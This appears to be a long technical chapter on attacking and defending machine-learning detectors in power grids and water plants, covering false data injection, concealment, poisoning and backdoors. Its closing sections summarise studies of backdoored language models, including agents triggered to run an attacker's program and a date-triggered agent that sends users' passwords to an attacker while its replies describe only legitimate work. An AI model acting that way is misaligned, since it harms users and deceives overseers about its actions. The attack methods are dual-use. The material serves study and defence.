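Such detectors are attractive because they are only software. The alternatives, securing enough meters to rule out changes that conventional checks miss or installing synchronised measuring units, both require spending on equipment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, date the first use of machine learning for this purpose to 2016. They trained a neural network on 30,000 simulated sets of 186 readings from the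 118-bus grid, half of them falsified in a way that conventional checks miss. It caught 98.6 per cent of the falsifications.

The attacker now has two tests to pass. The August 2026 IEEE task force report by Zografopoulos and colleagues concludes that attackers mostly fail when they take a falsification that passes the residual test and add the kind of small perturbation that deceives image classifiers. One such perturbation is the single step along the gradient's sign that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. In the report's comparison, strengthening the perturbation of an image quickly raises the attack's success rate while the image looks almost unchanged. Against a grid detector, success stays low as the perturbation grows, and the residual climbs steadily, crossing the alarm threshold before the attack works often enough to be useful. The comparison comes from a 2025 conference paper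 by Yexiang Chen and three colleagues. Chen is also an author of the task force report, so the paper and the report count as one piece of evidence.

The small example shows why. The residual depends only on the first reading minus the second minus the third. A sign step moves each reading up or down by $\varepsilon$, so this quantity rises or falls by $\varepsilon$ or $3\varepsilon$, which leaves a residual of at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$. In the larger 118-bus grid, the undetectable changes span only 117 of 490 dimensions. A perturbation that ignores $H$ would on average have $373/490$, or 76 per cent, of its squared length in directions that enlarge the residual.

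*Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, an earlier paper from 2019, seems to contradict this. It applied the same one-step method to voltage signals from three buses and made a classifier name the wrong cause for a disturbance. It claimed that the altered signals could escape the conventional bad-data check. But the attack targeted an event classifier, not a detector guarding state estimation, and three voltage signals probably give the check much less to compare than hundreds of readings. The task force's finding depends on redundancy, so it may not hold for every model in a grid.

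### Attacks adapted to the physics

The attacker can satisfy both tests by considering only perturbations of the form $Hc'$. The total change is then $H(c + c')$, which has the same undetectable form, and the attacker chooses $c'$ so that the learned detector also accepts the result.

Li and colleagues tested this attack against their detector with full knowledge of its weights. The table gives the share of falsifications the detector still caught. The ranges cover three search settings, and the last column is for a detector they had trained on examples of the attack.

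| Readings the attacker controls (of 186) | Caught by the ordinary detector | Caught after training on such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9% | 5.9–15% |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9% | 43.1–47.2% |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0% | 61.0–63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9% | 62.2–69.3% |

The detector had caught nearly all attacks but now missed more than four in five. The extra training only partly helped, and it increased training time from about 10 seconds to 650. It also left overall accuracy at 96.5 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for the ordinary detector. However, the attacker is in a very strong position here, since even 75 readings are 40 per cent of the total. With 186 readings and 117 angles, an attacker who controls at least 70 readings can always make an undetectable change.

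In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) built similar attacks on 14-, 30- and 118-bus grids, in both the linear and the nonlinear model. Their attacker may alter only the readings that were already falsified in the original attack, and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. They treat a single neural network as defenceless against such an attack and propose moving-target defence, which keeps changing the detectors and the lines' electrical properties so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

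Deceiving the detector also makes the attacker give up part of the intended falsification, a loss that doesn't arise with image classifiers. An attacker of an image classifier only needs to mislead it, but an attacker of a grid wants to create a particular false belief about the network, and the perturbation that deceives the detector alters that belief. If the detector in the small example flags any value of angle 1 above 0.35, an attacker who wants the control centre to accept a value of 0.4 has to settle for 0.35, which is half the intended error. Zografopoulos and colleagues report this as a general pattern among attacks adapted to the physics, where those that succeed more often tend to keep less of the original falsification.

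The figures in Li and colleagues fit this. The perturbation that deceived their detector ranged from about half the size of the total false data to nearly its full size, so the final false data may have differed considerably from what the attacker started with. This is a problem mainly for an attacker who wants a specific result, such as hiding one overloaded line or changing one price, rather than any large error.

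Other researchers use a neural network to generate the false readings, so the attacker does not have to derive them from $H$. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that six such attacks can be detected from the residual because the forged readings contain too little noise. A test with both an upper and a lower limit, which also flags suspiciously small residuals, caught 89 to 99 per cent of them without training on examples of attacks. The lower limit would be useless against a falsification of the form $Hc$, because the attacker adds $Hc$ to genuine readings, which keep their ordinary errors. For now, the attacks that need less knowledge of the grid also seem easier to catch.

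### Forecasts of demand and renewable power

Attack methods developed for images fail against state estimation because a falsified reading conflicts with readings from other meters. Forecasts lack this protection, since tomorrow's demand cannot be measured today. The physical constraints that Zografopoulos and colleagues describe for detectors therefore protect forecasting models much less. Li and colleagues note that other researchers have already designed adversarial attacks on the regression models used to forecast load.

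The effect of a false forecast depends on whether it is too high or too low. In an invented example, demand at tomorrow's evening peak will be 1,300 megawatts and wind will supply 300. Conventional power stations must cover the remaining 1,000, which is called the net load. The operator schedules enough generation to meet the forecast net load, plus a reserve of 50 megawatts, the capacity of the largest generator.

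| Forecast net load (MW) | Scheduled, with reserve (MW) | Margin over the real 1,000 MW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 50 | The grid can lose its largest generator |
| 970 | 1,020 | 20 | Losing that generator leaves it 30 MW short |
| 940 | 990 | −10 | It is short even if nothing fails |
| 1,030 | 1,080 | 80 | It pays for 30 MW that it does not need |

An attacker can produce the forecast of 970 by lowering the demand forecast by 2.3 per cent or raising the wind forecast by 10 per cent. Either change uses up more than half the reserve, but supply still meets demand and nothing looks wrong until a generator fails. An error in the opposite direction only wastes money. Zografopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that an electricity price forecast that misses a coming scarcity can leave a grid with too little reserve, while one that is too high mainly makes scheduling inefficient.

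If the operator notices the error in time, the damage is financial. Suppose staff see in the late afternoon that demand is running above the forecast, and they buy 30 megawatts for two hours from fast-starting stations. They pay 200 dollars per megawatt-hour instead of the 50 they would have paid the day before, so the extra cost is $30 \times 2 \times 150 = 9{,}000$ dollars. Frequent updates limit the harm in this way, unless the attacker also falsifies them.

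Repeating the attack also makes it easier to detect. Suppose the forecast normally misses by about 30 megawatts in either direction. A single miss of 30 megawatts would look ordinary. Over 20 days, however, random errors would average out to about $30/\sqrt{20}$, or 7 megawatts, so an average miss of 30 would stand out clearly. Detection takes longer if the errors of neighbouring days resemble one another. A biased forecast is therefore more likely to go unnoticed on a single evening than over a long campaign, but it would do serious harm that evening only if it coincided with a generator failure or some other trouble.

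Attackers could also affect the grid through the price forecasts that battery owners use to decide when to charge and discharge. If a false forecast puts the price peak at three in the afternoon instead of seven in the evening, the batteries may be empty when the grid needs them, even though every meter reading and the demand forecast are correct.

### What the simulations leave out

The success rates for attacks on detectors come from synthetic data. Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues generated their readings with the same standard power-flow software. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, each load varies at random within 20 per cent of its usual value, the meters' errors follow a bell curve, and meters cover the entire grid. They argue that real load profiles would give similar results because their detector judges each set of readings separately. However, the form of the meters'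 errors can affect detection. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* reports that the two-sided test caught between 70 and 88 per cent of one type of attack on a 14-bus grid under four other kinds of noise. The test did worst when the noise had frequent large errors or when errors at different meters were related.

Attacks are also far too common in the training data. Half of Li and colleagues' examples were falsified, whereas a real control centre might go for years without an attack. Judging by their accuracy figures, the detector wrongly flags about 0.8 per cent of genuine readings. That would mean two or three false alarms a day if it checked a new set every five minutes, or about 170 if it checked every four seconds, which is within the usual range for collecting readings. Operators would probably raise the detector's threshold to reduce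 the false alarms, but attacks would then be easier to hide.

These detectors judge each set of readings alone, so the attacker in the simulations doesn't have to keep a false history consistent, as the attacker in the water tank example did. In a working grid, the attacker would have to change the false state gradually as demand changes. Li and colleagues point out that each calculation also has to finish before the next readings arrive, typically within 2 to 4 seconds.

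The most important omission from the simulations is the chance that an attacker gains the necessary access. The detection rates in the table above apply to an attacker who already controls at least 75 readings, knows $H$ and has a copy of the detector. The probability of deception in the previous section's risk product includes the chance of getting that far. A detection rate of 4 per cent therefore doesn't mean that 96 per cent of real attempts would succeed.

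The experiments on state estimation also end once the control centre has accepted a false state. Liu and colleagues warn that later steps could amplify the error and lead to large blackouts, but they did not simulate those steps and called for more research on them. Li and colleagues cite a separate analysis which found that a false estimate could lead an operator to cut off customers unnecessarily. Some equipment does not rely on the estimate. For example, a protective relay that disconnects an overloaded line normally measures the current on the spot, so it responds to the real load even when the estimate is false.

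## Learned alarms in water and industrial plants

A waterworks or chemical plant is harder to model than a power grid, where well-known equations relate the meter readings to one another. Readings in these plants depend on the combined effects of pumps, valves, chemistry and the control program, and engineers would have to build an accurate model for each plant separately. They can avoid most of that work by training an anomaly detector on records of normal operation. The detector doesn't require examples of attacks, which would be hard to collect without putting the plant's own equipment at risk.

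### Prediction, error and threshold

Some detectors predict the next set of readings from earlier ones. Others reconstruct the present set with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. After training on normal data, it copies normal readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. Either way, the detector has an expected value $\hat{x}_i$ for each of the $n$ readings $x_i$, and it computes the average squared error:

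$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction error $E$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied an autoencoder whose designers had set $\theta$ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors in the training data. One normal set of readings in 200 exceeds such a threshold, so the design allows for some false alarms.

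The invented water tank illustrates the tradeoff in setting the threshold. Suppose a detector predicts the tank's level every 15 minutes from the previous level and the flow readings, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A leak that drains 3 cubic metres between checks would leave the level 3 centimetres below the prediction.

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching the leak at one check |
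|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 4 or 5 a day | 84% |
| 3 cm | one every 4 days | 50% |
| 4 cm | one every 165 days | 16% |

Because a leak lasts, the detector has more than one chance to catch it. If the errors are independent, the 3-centimetre threshold catches the leak within four checks 94 per cent of the time. The detector can also average the last four errors, which halves the noise. A threshold of 2 centimetres on that average gives about as few false alarms as 4 centimetres on a single error. It still catches 98 per cent of such leaks, but only once they have lasted an hour.

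Real detectors face the same trade-off. Erba and colleagues tuned theirs on two sets of water distribution data, one simulated and one from a physical testbed, a small working plant built for experiments. It wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of normal readings in both. With nobody trying to deceive it, its recall, the share of attack readings it flagged, was 0.60 on the simulated data and 0.68 on the testbed data. When they ran it live on the testbed for seven hours without any anomaly, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, a rate that would interrupt operators about seven times a day.

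### Making the readings look normal

An attacker who wants to change the process without triggering an alarm has to keep the error below the threshold. How much that restricts the attacker depends on which readings they control.

If the attacker controls only the tank's level gauge and the flow readings are true, a threshold of 3 centimetres lets the real level rise by just under 3 centimetres per check, or 12 centimetres an hour, while the reported level stays the same. Starting from 3 metres, the tank overflows after about 17 hours, unless the float switch at 4.5 metres stops the pump after 12.5 hours. A detector that adds up its errors over time does better, because the errors the attacker causes are all in the same direction. If it tolerates a steady bias of only 1 centimetre per check, the overflow takes 50 hours.

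In both cases, the detector slowed the attacker without identifying him. In 2016, David Urbina and colleagues proposed judging detectors by this effect. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) summarises their measure as a comparison between the time between false alarms and the furthest an undetected attacker can push the process in a given time. Tests that add up errors over time performed better than tests that treat each moment separately.

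If the attacker also controls the flow readings, the restriction no longer applies. He can report a steady level and a balanced flow while the pump runs at full power, so the detector receives readings that are false but consistent with each other.

The effect of false readings also depends on where the attacker inserts them. Between the gauge and the controller, they change what the controller does, so they can cause the overflow as well as hide it. If the attacker inserts them between the controller and the detector, they only hide the overflow, and the attacker needs another way to run the pump. Erba and colleagues assume this second case and do not study the physical attack itself.

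### Making the alarm useless

An attacker can also cause so many false alarms that operators stop heeding them. In Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, this is an attack on the detector's availability, while concealment is an attack on its integrity.

At the 3-centimetre threshold, the tank's operators get about 95 false alarms a year. If there is one real leak a year, roughly one alarm in 96 is true. An attacker who can shift the level reading by 4 centimetres at odd moments could add ten false alarms a day, and after a month only one alarm in several hundred would have been worth a visit. The staff may then ignore the alarm or raise the threshold. Raising it from 3 to 4 centimetres cuts the chance of catching the leak at a single check from 50 to 16 per cent. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model to cause this.

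This method draws attention, which is a drawback for the attacker. A technician sent to check a gauge that keeps raising alarms may replace it or find the tampering. The experiments on learned detectors tested classifiers, so they don't show whether operators would start ignoring the alarm before that happened. They do suggest that false alarms are easy to produce. In the simulated water network, Erba and colleagues found that an attacker who replaced some of the readings with old recordings often set off more alarms than if he had hidden nothing, because the recorded readings no longer matched the real ones.

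### A grid classifier that was already failing

Some detectors in this field are supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled attacks rather than from normal data alone. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Anthi, Williams and colleagues tested two classifiers of this kind. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other was J48, a single decision tree. Their data came from a small power system with two generators and four breakers, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

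The attacker in this experiment had the full data set but did not know which classifier he faced. He altered the attack records until they deceived his own neural network, and relied on them to deceive the real target too. According to the paper's summary, the F1-score, which is not the share of attacks detected, fell by 16 percentage points for the forest and 20 for the tree. However, the forest's reported scores, 0.67 before and 0.57 after, differ by 10 points.

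The more serious problem is that the classifiers performed poorly even without an attack. Their F1-scores on unaltered test data were 0.67 and 0.66, although they had scored 0.93 and 0.87 in an earlier round of testing. In the attack that hurt the forest most, it still flagged 56 per cent of the altered attack records, but it also flagged 68 per cent of the unaltered normal records. Operators would have switched off an alarm with that many false positives even if nobody had attacked it.

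Altering the attack records sometimes made them easier to catch. With a different choice of how many measurements to change and by how much, the forest flagged 95 per cent of them. Anthi and colleagues then retrained both classifiers with a fifth of the altered records included, and the F1-scores rose to 0.76 and 0.80. The experiment shows that alterations that fool one kind of model can also fool another on industrial data, but it is a poor measure of how much a working alarm's performance would drop.

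### Concealment on water and pipeline testbeds

In *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (2017), Feng, Li and colleagues trained a program on intercepted signals to generate false readings that passed for normal ones. They tested it on data from water-treatment and gas-pipeline testbeds, against a detector whose workings the attacker did not know. The attacker had to monitor the plant's signals for some time but needed little other knowledge of the plant.

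Two years later, *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) counted how many readings an attacker would have to falsify to hide each of the recorded attacks on the water-treatment testbed. The detector accumulated its prediction errors, as in the tank example. Some attempts at concealment failed because of ordinary sensor noise. A few attacks, including two on water quality, needed no concealment because they had not set off an alarm.

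Erba and colleagues asked most directly what happens when the attacker controls only part of the plant. Their simulated network has 43 variables, sampled every 15 minutes. Their physical testbed, called WADI, belongs to the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and they used 82 of its sensors, sampled every second. They compared three attackers:

- The first replays readings recorded on an earlier day.
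- The second has white-box knowledge of the detector and its threshold, and adjusts the readings that fit worst until the error is small enough.
- The third has only black-box knowledge. He trains his own network on normal traffic and uses it to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones.

The table gives the detector's recall, so a lower number means better concealment.

| What the attacker can alter | Method | Simulated network | WADI |
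|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All readings | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All readings | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All readings | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Sensors on one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Sensors on one controller | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Sensors on one controller | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Sensors on one controller, and he can read no others | Black-box | 0.39 | 0.45 |

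Machine learning helps an attacker who controls only some of the sensor readings. On WADI, a white-box attacker cut the detector's recall to 0.12 by controlling 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who controls every reading gains nothing from machine learning, because replaying a recording of last week's readings works as well or better.

The paper concludes that replay fails, and raises extra alarms, if the attacker controls less than 95 per cent of the readings, but its own results are mixed. Replaying only the sensors on one controller lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36 in the simulated network and changed it little on WADI. Small differences in the table probably deserve little weight. For example, the black-box attacker on WADI did slightly better after training on 16 hours of normal data (recall of 0.24) than on the full set (0.31), which is hard to explain except as chance.

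Recall here is the share of readings during attacks that the detector flags, not the share of attacks it detects. If the detector flags 14 per cent of the readings during an attack that lasts hours, an operator still gets a warning, though perhaps a late one. Whether an attack stays hidden depends on how the flagged readings are distributed, which an average does not show. In the more informative live test on WADI, Erba and colleagues repeated five manipulations lasting from 1 to 22 minutes. The detector noticed four of them when they were not concealed and none when they were concealed with either learned method. The attacker in that test could alter the readings of all 62 sensors in use, and the researchers simulated this interference.

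### Simpler fakes

*No Need to Know Physics* examined four detectors of other kinds, all published at leading security conferences. The attacker knew neither the plant's physics nor the alarm thresholds, and prepared the false readings in advance. The crudest method replaced each sensor's signal with a constant value, its long-run average. Another drew random values with the same average and spread as the real signal, and a third replayed old recordings.

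Three of the four detectors failed against some of these fakes, and in at least one case a constant signal reduced recall to zero. A person would notice a gauge that never moves, but the detectors had learned to tolerate constant readings because such readings often occur in normal operation. Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that these detectors had not reliably learned the physical behaviour of the plant, even though they had done well in tests on recorded attacks.

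The fourth detector resisted attack, which the researchers attribute to the properties it checks. In a real process, related sensors agree, readings change smoothly, and the noise has a characteristic pattern. A fake that gets one of these right may get another wrong. A constant signal, for instance, passes a check on averages but has no noise. Later work on defences builds on this by explicitly checking readings against physical laws. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) applies such checks to detectors that several water operators train jointly.

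### Newer results

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 use newer models but show the same main pattern. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried to strengthen detectors for the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the same Singapore university as WADI. They trained three classifiers on a mixture of normal operating records and altered attack records that they had generated, and they report 95 per cent accuracy.

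Accuracy is misleading here because 88 per cent of the test records are normal. One of the three classifiers reached 88 per cent accuracy by labeling every record as normal. The best one raised no false alarms but missed 19,840 of the 53,900 attack records, or 37 per cent. Mustafa and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen, but they had made the altered training records from that same set of attacks, so the detector might do worse against new kinds of attack.

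In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained a program to attack a testbed that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. The program practiced by trial and error in a simulated copy of the plant, with a reward for disturbing the process and a penalty for being conspicuous, and learned when to delay control signals by small amounts. The researchers then tested it on the physical equipment against five neural-network detectors.

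Those detectors had caught between 84 and 99 per cent of the records from a crude attack with random delays. Against the learned attack, they caught about 70 per cent when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, as little as 28 per cent when he had partial knowledge of it, and less than 1 per cent when he had full knowledge. When the attacker knew nothing, about half of the detectors' alarms were false, which would make the true ones easier to dismiss.

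Pasikhani and colleagues exclude detectors that check physical relationships, the kind most likely to resist the attack. They also expect their method to transfer less well to fast machinery and safety circuits, where even a delay of milliseconds may stand out.

### A few small plants

Much of this evidence comes from the same few installations. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) lists SWaT and WADI among the most widely used benchmarks in water security research. Of the nine detectors that Erba and Tippenhauer classify, six were tested on SWaT or a simulation of it. If attacks on SWaT are unusually easy to hide or detect, the results in a large part of the literature are skewed in the same way.

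SWaT is a real treatment plant with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators, but it produces only about 19 litres of water a minute. Its standard data set covers eleven days, seven of normal operation and four in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. Operation of a full-scale waterworks changes with seasons, holidays, repairs and new pumps. A detector trained on one week of normal operation would raise false alarms at many of these changes, and its operators would have to make it less sensitive.

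The number of attacks is small because they are hard to design, and that difficulty also affects the threat from real attackers. According to *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the researchers had to study how the stages of the plant interact before they could design an attack, and some of their attacks then had an unintended effect or none. They had documentation, permission and unlimited access to a plant far smaller than a city's, but they lacked what engineers call process comprehension, the understanding of a particular plant that an attacker needs to cause a chosen physical effect. Umer and colleagues automated the search and generated more than 100,000 candidate patterns, but when they tried a selection on the plant, some described what it was already doing and at least one had no visible effect.

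Mechanical protection is also largely missing from the results. A detector experiment ends when the software labels a reading normal or abnormal, so it doesn't show whether a float switch, relief valve or overflow pipe would have limited the harm.

### What deception adds for a strong attacker

Most attackers in these experiments can already falsify many readings, and someone, usually the same person, can already send harmful commands to the equipment. Such an attacker can damage the process without deceiving the detector, so it is reasonable to ask why he would bother to deceive it.

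Stealth gives the attacker time to act undetected. Erba and Tippenhauer give this and covering the attacker's tracks as reasons for stealth, and cite Stuxnet, the malware that changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges while false readings hid the change.

The value of that time depends on how fast the damage happens. Suppose the attacker runs the tank's pump so that the level rises by 20 centimetres every quarter of an hour. If the detector works, it raises an alarm at the first check, and an operator who needs another half hour stops the pump when the level is at 3.6 metres. If the attacker has deceived the detector, nobody intervenes, and the tank overflows after two and a half hours. A float switch would stop the pump at 4.5 metres, after a little under two hours. The deception would then raise the final level by 90 centimetres without causing a flood.

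Hiding an attack adds little when the damage is fast. If a sudden pressure surge bursts a pipe within seconds, an alarm would have come too late anyway, and the burst is obvious afterwards. An attacker who causes slow damage may have all the time he needs, but he has to keep the effect small enough that nobody notices it in the product, the electricity bill or the equipment. When Pasikhani and colleagues tested different settings, the one they chose for their main experiments reduced the plant's output by about 4 per cent and made its actuators work about 8 per cent more often. If wear is proportional to use, a valve that would have lasted ten years would last about nine years and three months.

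The time gained also depends on what the detector would have caught. An alarm that already misses a third of attack readings is a limited obstacle, so the drop in recall overstates what an attacker gains by hiding from it. The attacker often cannot tell whether the concealment is working, because testing it on the live plant could set off the alarm. The detector is also seldom the only way to discover an attack. Customers notice when the water tastes of chlorine, and an operator on rounds may look into the tank.

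## Corrupted training data, tampered models and planted instructions

The attacks on state estimation and learned alarms all require the attacker to falsify readings during the attack. An attacker can also corrupt the records a model learns from months earlier, or tamper with the model from outside the plant before the operator installs it. Language models add another route, because anyone who can supply a document for the model to read can try to give the model instructions.

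### A detector that retrains every month

Suppose a detector checks the level of the invented water tank every midnight. It learns the average midnight level, normally 3 metres, from the past month's records and raises an alarm if a reading differs from it by more than half a metre. It retrains each month because demand changes with the seasons. An attacker who controls the gauge wants to report 2 metres one night so that the controller keeps pumping until the tank overflows, but at present that reading would set off the alarm.

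He therefore starts with small errors, and only for a few minutes around midnight, so that the controller hardly reacts.

| | Reported midnight level | Average the detector learns | Lowest level it then accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Month 1 | 2.8 m | 2.8 m | 2.3 m |
| Month 2 | 2.6 m | 2.6 m | 2.1 m |
| Month 3 | 2.4 m | 2.4 m | 1.9 m |

None of these readings raises an alarm, and in the fourth month the detector accepts a reading of 2 metres. By then a genuine reading of 3 metres is 0.6 metres above the average and would set off the alarm, so the attacker can't skip a night of false readings.

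He could falsify only a share $p$ of the nights and each time report the lowest level that the detector accepts. The genuine readings then keep pulling the average back up, and it settles at

$$3 - 0.5 \times \frac{p}{1-p} \ \text{metres}.$$

If the attacker falsifies one night in five, the average never falls below 2.875 metres and the detector never accepts less than 2.375. If he falsifies half the nights, the limit approaches 2 metres. If the detector learned from three years of records, its limit would barely change, since a month at 2.8 metres lowers the average by about half a centimetre, but it would also be slow to adapt when the town's demand really changed.

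Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, worked out this kind of attack for neural networks. Write $D$ for the genuine training records, $D_p$ for the false ones and $Y^a$ for the readings that the attacker plans to send on the day. He looks for

$$\min_{D_p} \ L(Y^a, w^*), \qquad \text{where } w^* \text{ are the weights that training on } D \text{ and } D_p \text{ produces}.$$

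The attacker chooses false records so that the retrained detector will not flag the planned attack. The false records must not raise an alarm, because the operator retrains only on data that passed the detector. Genuine data must not start to raise alarms either, but in the attack shown in the table it does so by the third month.

Kravchik and colleagues turned to poisoning because an attacker who controls only a few sensors can find it very hard to hide a physically significant attack from a trained detector. They report that their methods worked on synthetic and real industrial data. But their attacker knows the detector's weights and retraining schedule, and an attacker without the schedule would have to inject false records repeatedly. *Can't Boil This Frog*, from earlier in 2020, was more reassuring, concluding that neural-network detectors for physical processes resist poisoning better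 than models that classify images or malware. The tank example suggests that both could be right, because how far a detector shifts depends on how much genuine data it keeps learning from and whether those data contradict the false records.

### Backdoors and the tests that miss them

Gradual poisoning changes how a detector treats ordinary data, so somebody who compared this year's detector with last year's might notice. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour alone. The linear alarm from the first section computes a score $s$ and sounds when it exceeds 1.0. A tampered version might compute

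$$s' = s - 2t,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. A leak that scores 1.3 then scores −0.7 when the trigger accompanies it, and the alarm stays silent. For all other readings the two alarms give identical scores, so any test without the trigger will find them equally accurate.

The attacker doesn't have to write this extra term by hand. He can add training examples that look like leaks, except that they contain the trigger and are labeled "normal". If the model classified leaks in general as normal, it would get the genuine leaks in the training data wrong. It can fit both kinds of example by relying on the trigger, and training tends to produce a model that does so.

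More testing helps only if the tests include the trigger. Suppose the trigger is eight sensors each reading within a particular tenth of their range. If the readings were independent, this would happen once in 100 million sets of readings, or once in 190 years at one set a minute. Real readings depend on one another, so some combinations are much more common and others never occur. But an attacker who knows the plant can choose a rare combination that he can produce.

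### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that a few bad records can corrupt a language model even when its training set is very large. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, so in the main runs the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

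One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested. Those models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1 per cent, which for this model would mean about 600 times as much poisoned text.

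Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

This seems to be the opposite of the tank example, where the outcome depended on the share of false nights. The likely reason is that clean documents never contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against what it learns from the poisoned ones, whereas a correct reading of 3 metres directly contradicts a false one of 2.5. If so, an attacker has to outweigh the correct records to shift what a detector treats as normal, but doesn't need to outweigh clean data to plant a backdoor. Further training on clean text alone did, however, slowly weaken a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

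The figure of 250 documents means very little for industrial models, because it applies to language models and one simple behaviour. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents needed. That applies even more to a leak detector that learns from a plant's own historian, since somebody who can write to the historian can probably insert 10,000 false records about as easily as 250. The study does undermine the idea that a large clean archive protects against a small number of bad records.

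It matters more for the general language models that operators buy, since developers train those on text from the public web. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

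The largest model did this at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. Smaller models were less affected (13.1 per cent for the smallest with the file path). The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests of ability and the clean one 58.3, so the scores did not reveal the poisoning.

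However, 0.1 per cent of this training text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, in a single training run. Making a model write gibberish when triggered evidently takes far fewer poisoned documents than making it perform a chosen action after several later stages of clean training.

Other studies differ on whether backdoors survive further training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a later round of clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor from the previous stage, but Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training hardly affected theirs. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), one type of backdoor survived two rounds of a customer's fine-tuning almost intact. Another type kept up to 91 per cent of its effect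 in a small model but 4 per cent in one three times the size. An operator who fine-tunes a purchased model on plant records might remove a backdoor by accident, but cannot rely on this.

### From the sensor archive to the update

A model in a waterworks has usually passed through several hands. The table follows a typical one from its data to its latest version.

| Link | What an attacker there could change | Who receives the result |
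|---|---|---|
| Sensor archive | The records for the next retraining | One plant |
| Vendor | The training data, the labels or the finished model | Every customer who buys that model |
| Pre-trained model | The weights on which vendors build their products | Every vendor who starts from it, and their customers |
| Cloud service | The running model or its answers | Every connected customer, without any installation |
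| Update | The new version of the model | Every customer who installs it |

If a vendor supplies 40 waterworks, corrupting its model reaches all 40, whereas corrupting one plant's archive reaches only that plant. If that vendor and five others of the same size build on the same pre-trained model, tampering with it reaches 240. Not every plant would necessarily be damaged, because the trigger still has to appear at each one, and a wrong output that matters at one plant may be harmless at another with different pumps or safety equipment. But the attacker does the difficult part only once, and several plants could fail together.

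Operators may not know that they depend on such a chain. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and that vendors may not disclose functions that connect to outside systems. The vendor may also hold the plant's data, sometimes abroad. Collecting operational data in one place creates a further risk, because an attacker who steals it can plan a more precise physical effect. A vendor's archive could give attackers some of the understanding of the physical process that they otherwise lack.

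Researchers have tested the pre-trained model more directly than any other link. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes a free model that anyone can download and run as an agent. The agent works correctly until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. From then on, it also sends the user's passwords or access keys to the attacker. It did so on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, and its replies described only the legitimate work.

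Acceptance tests can miss hidden behaviour that is triggered by a date. A plant could test equipment one year, find nothing wrong, and have the behaviour begin the next.

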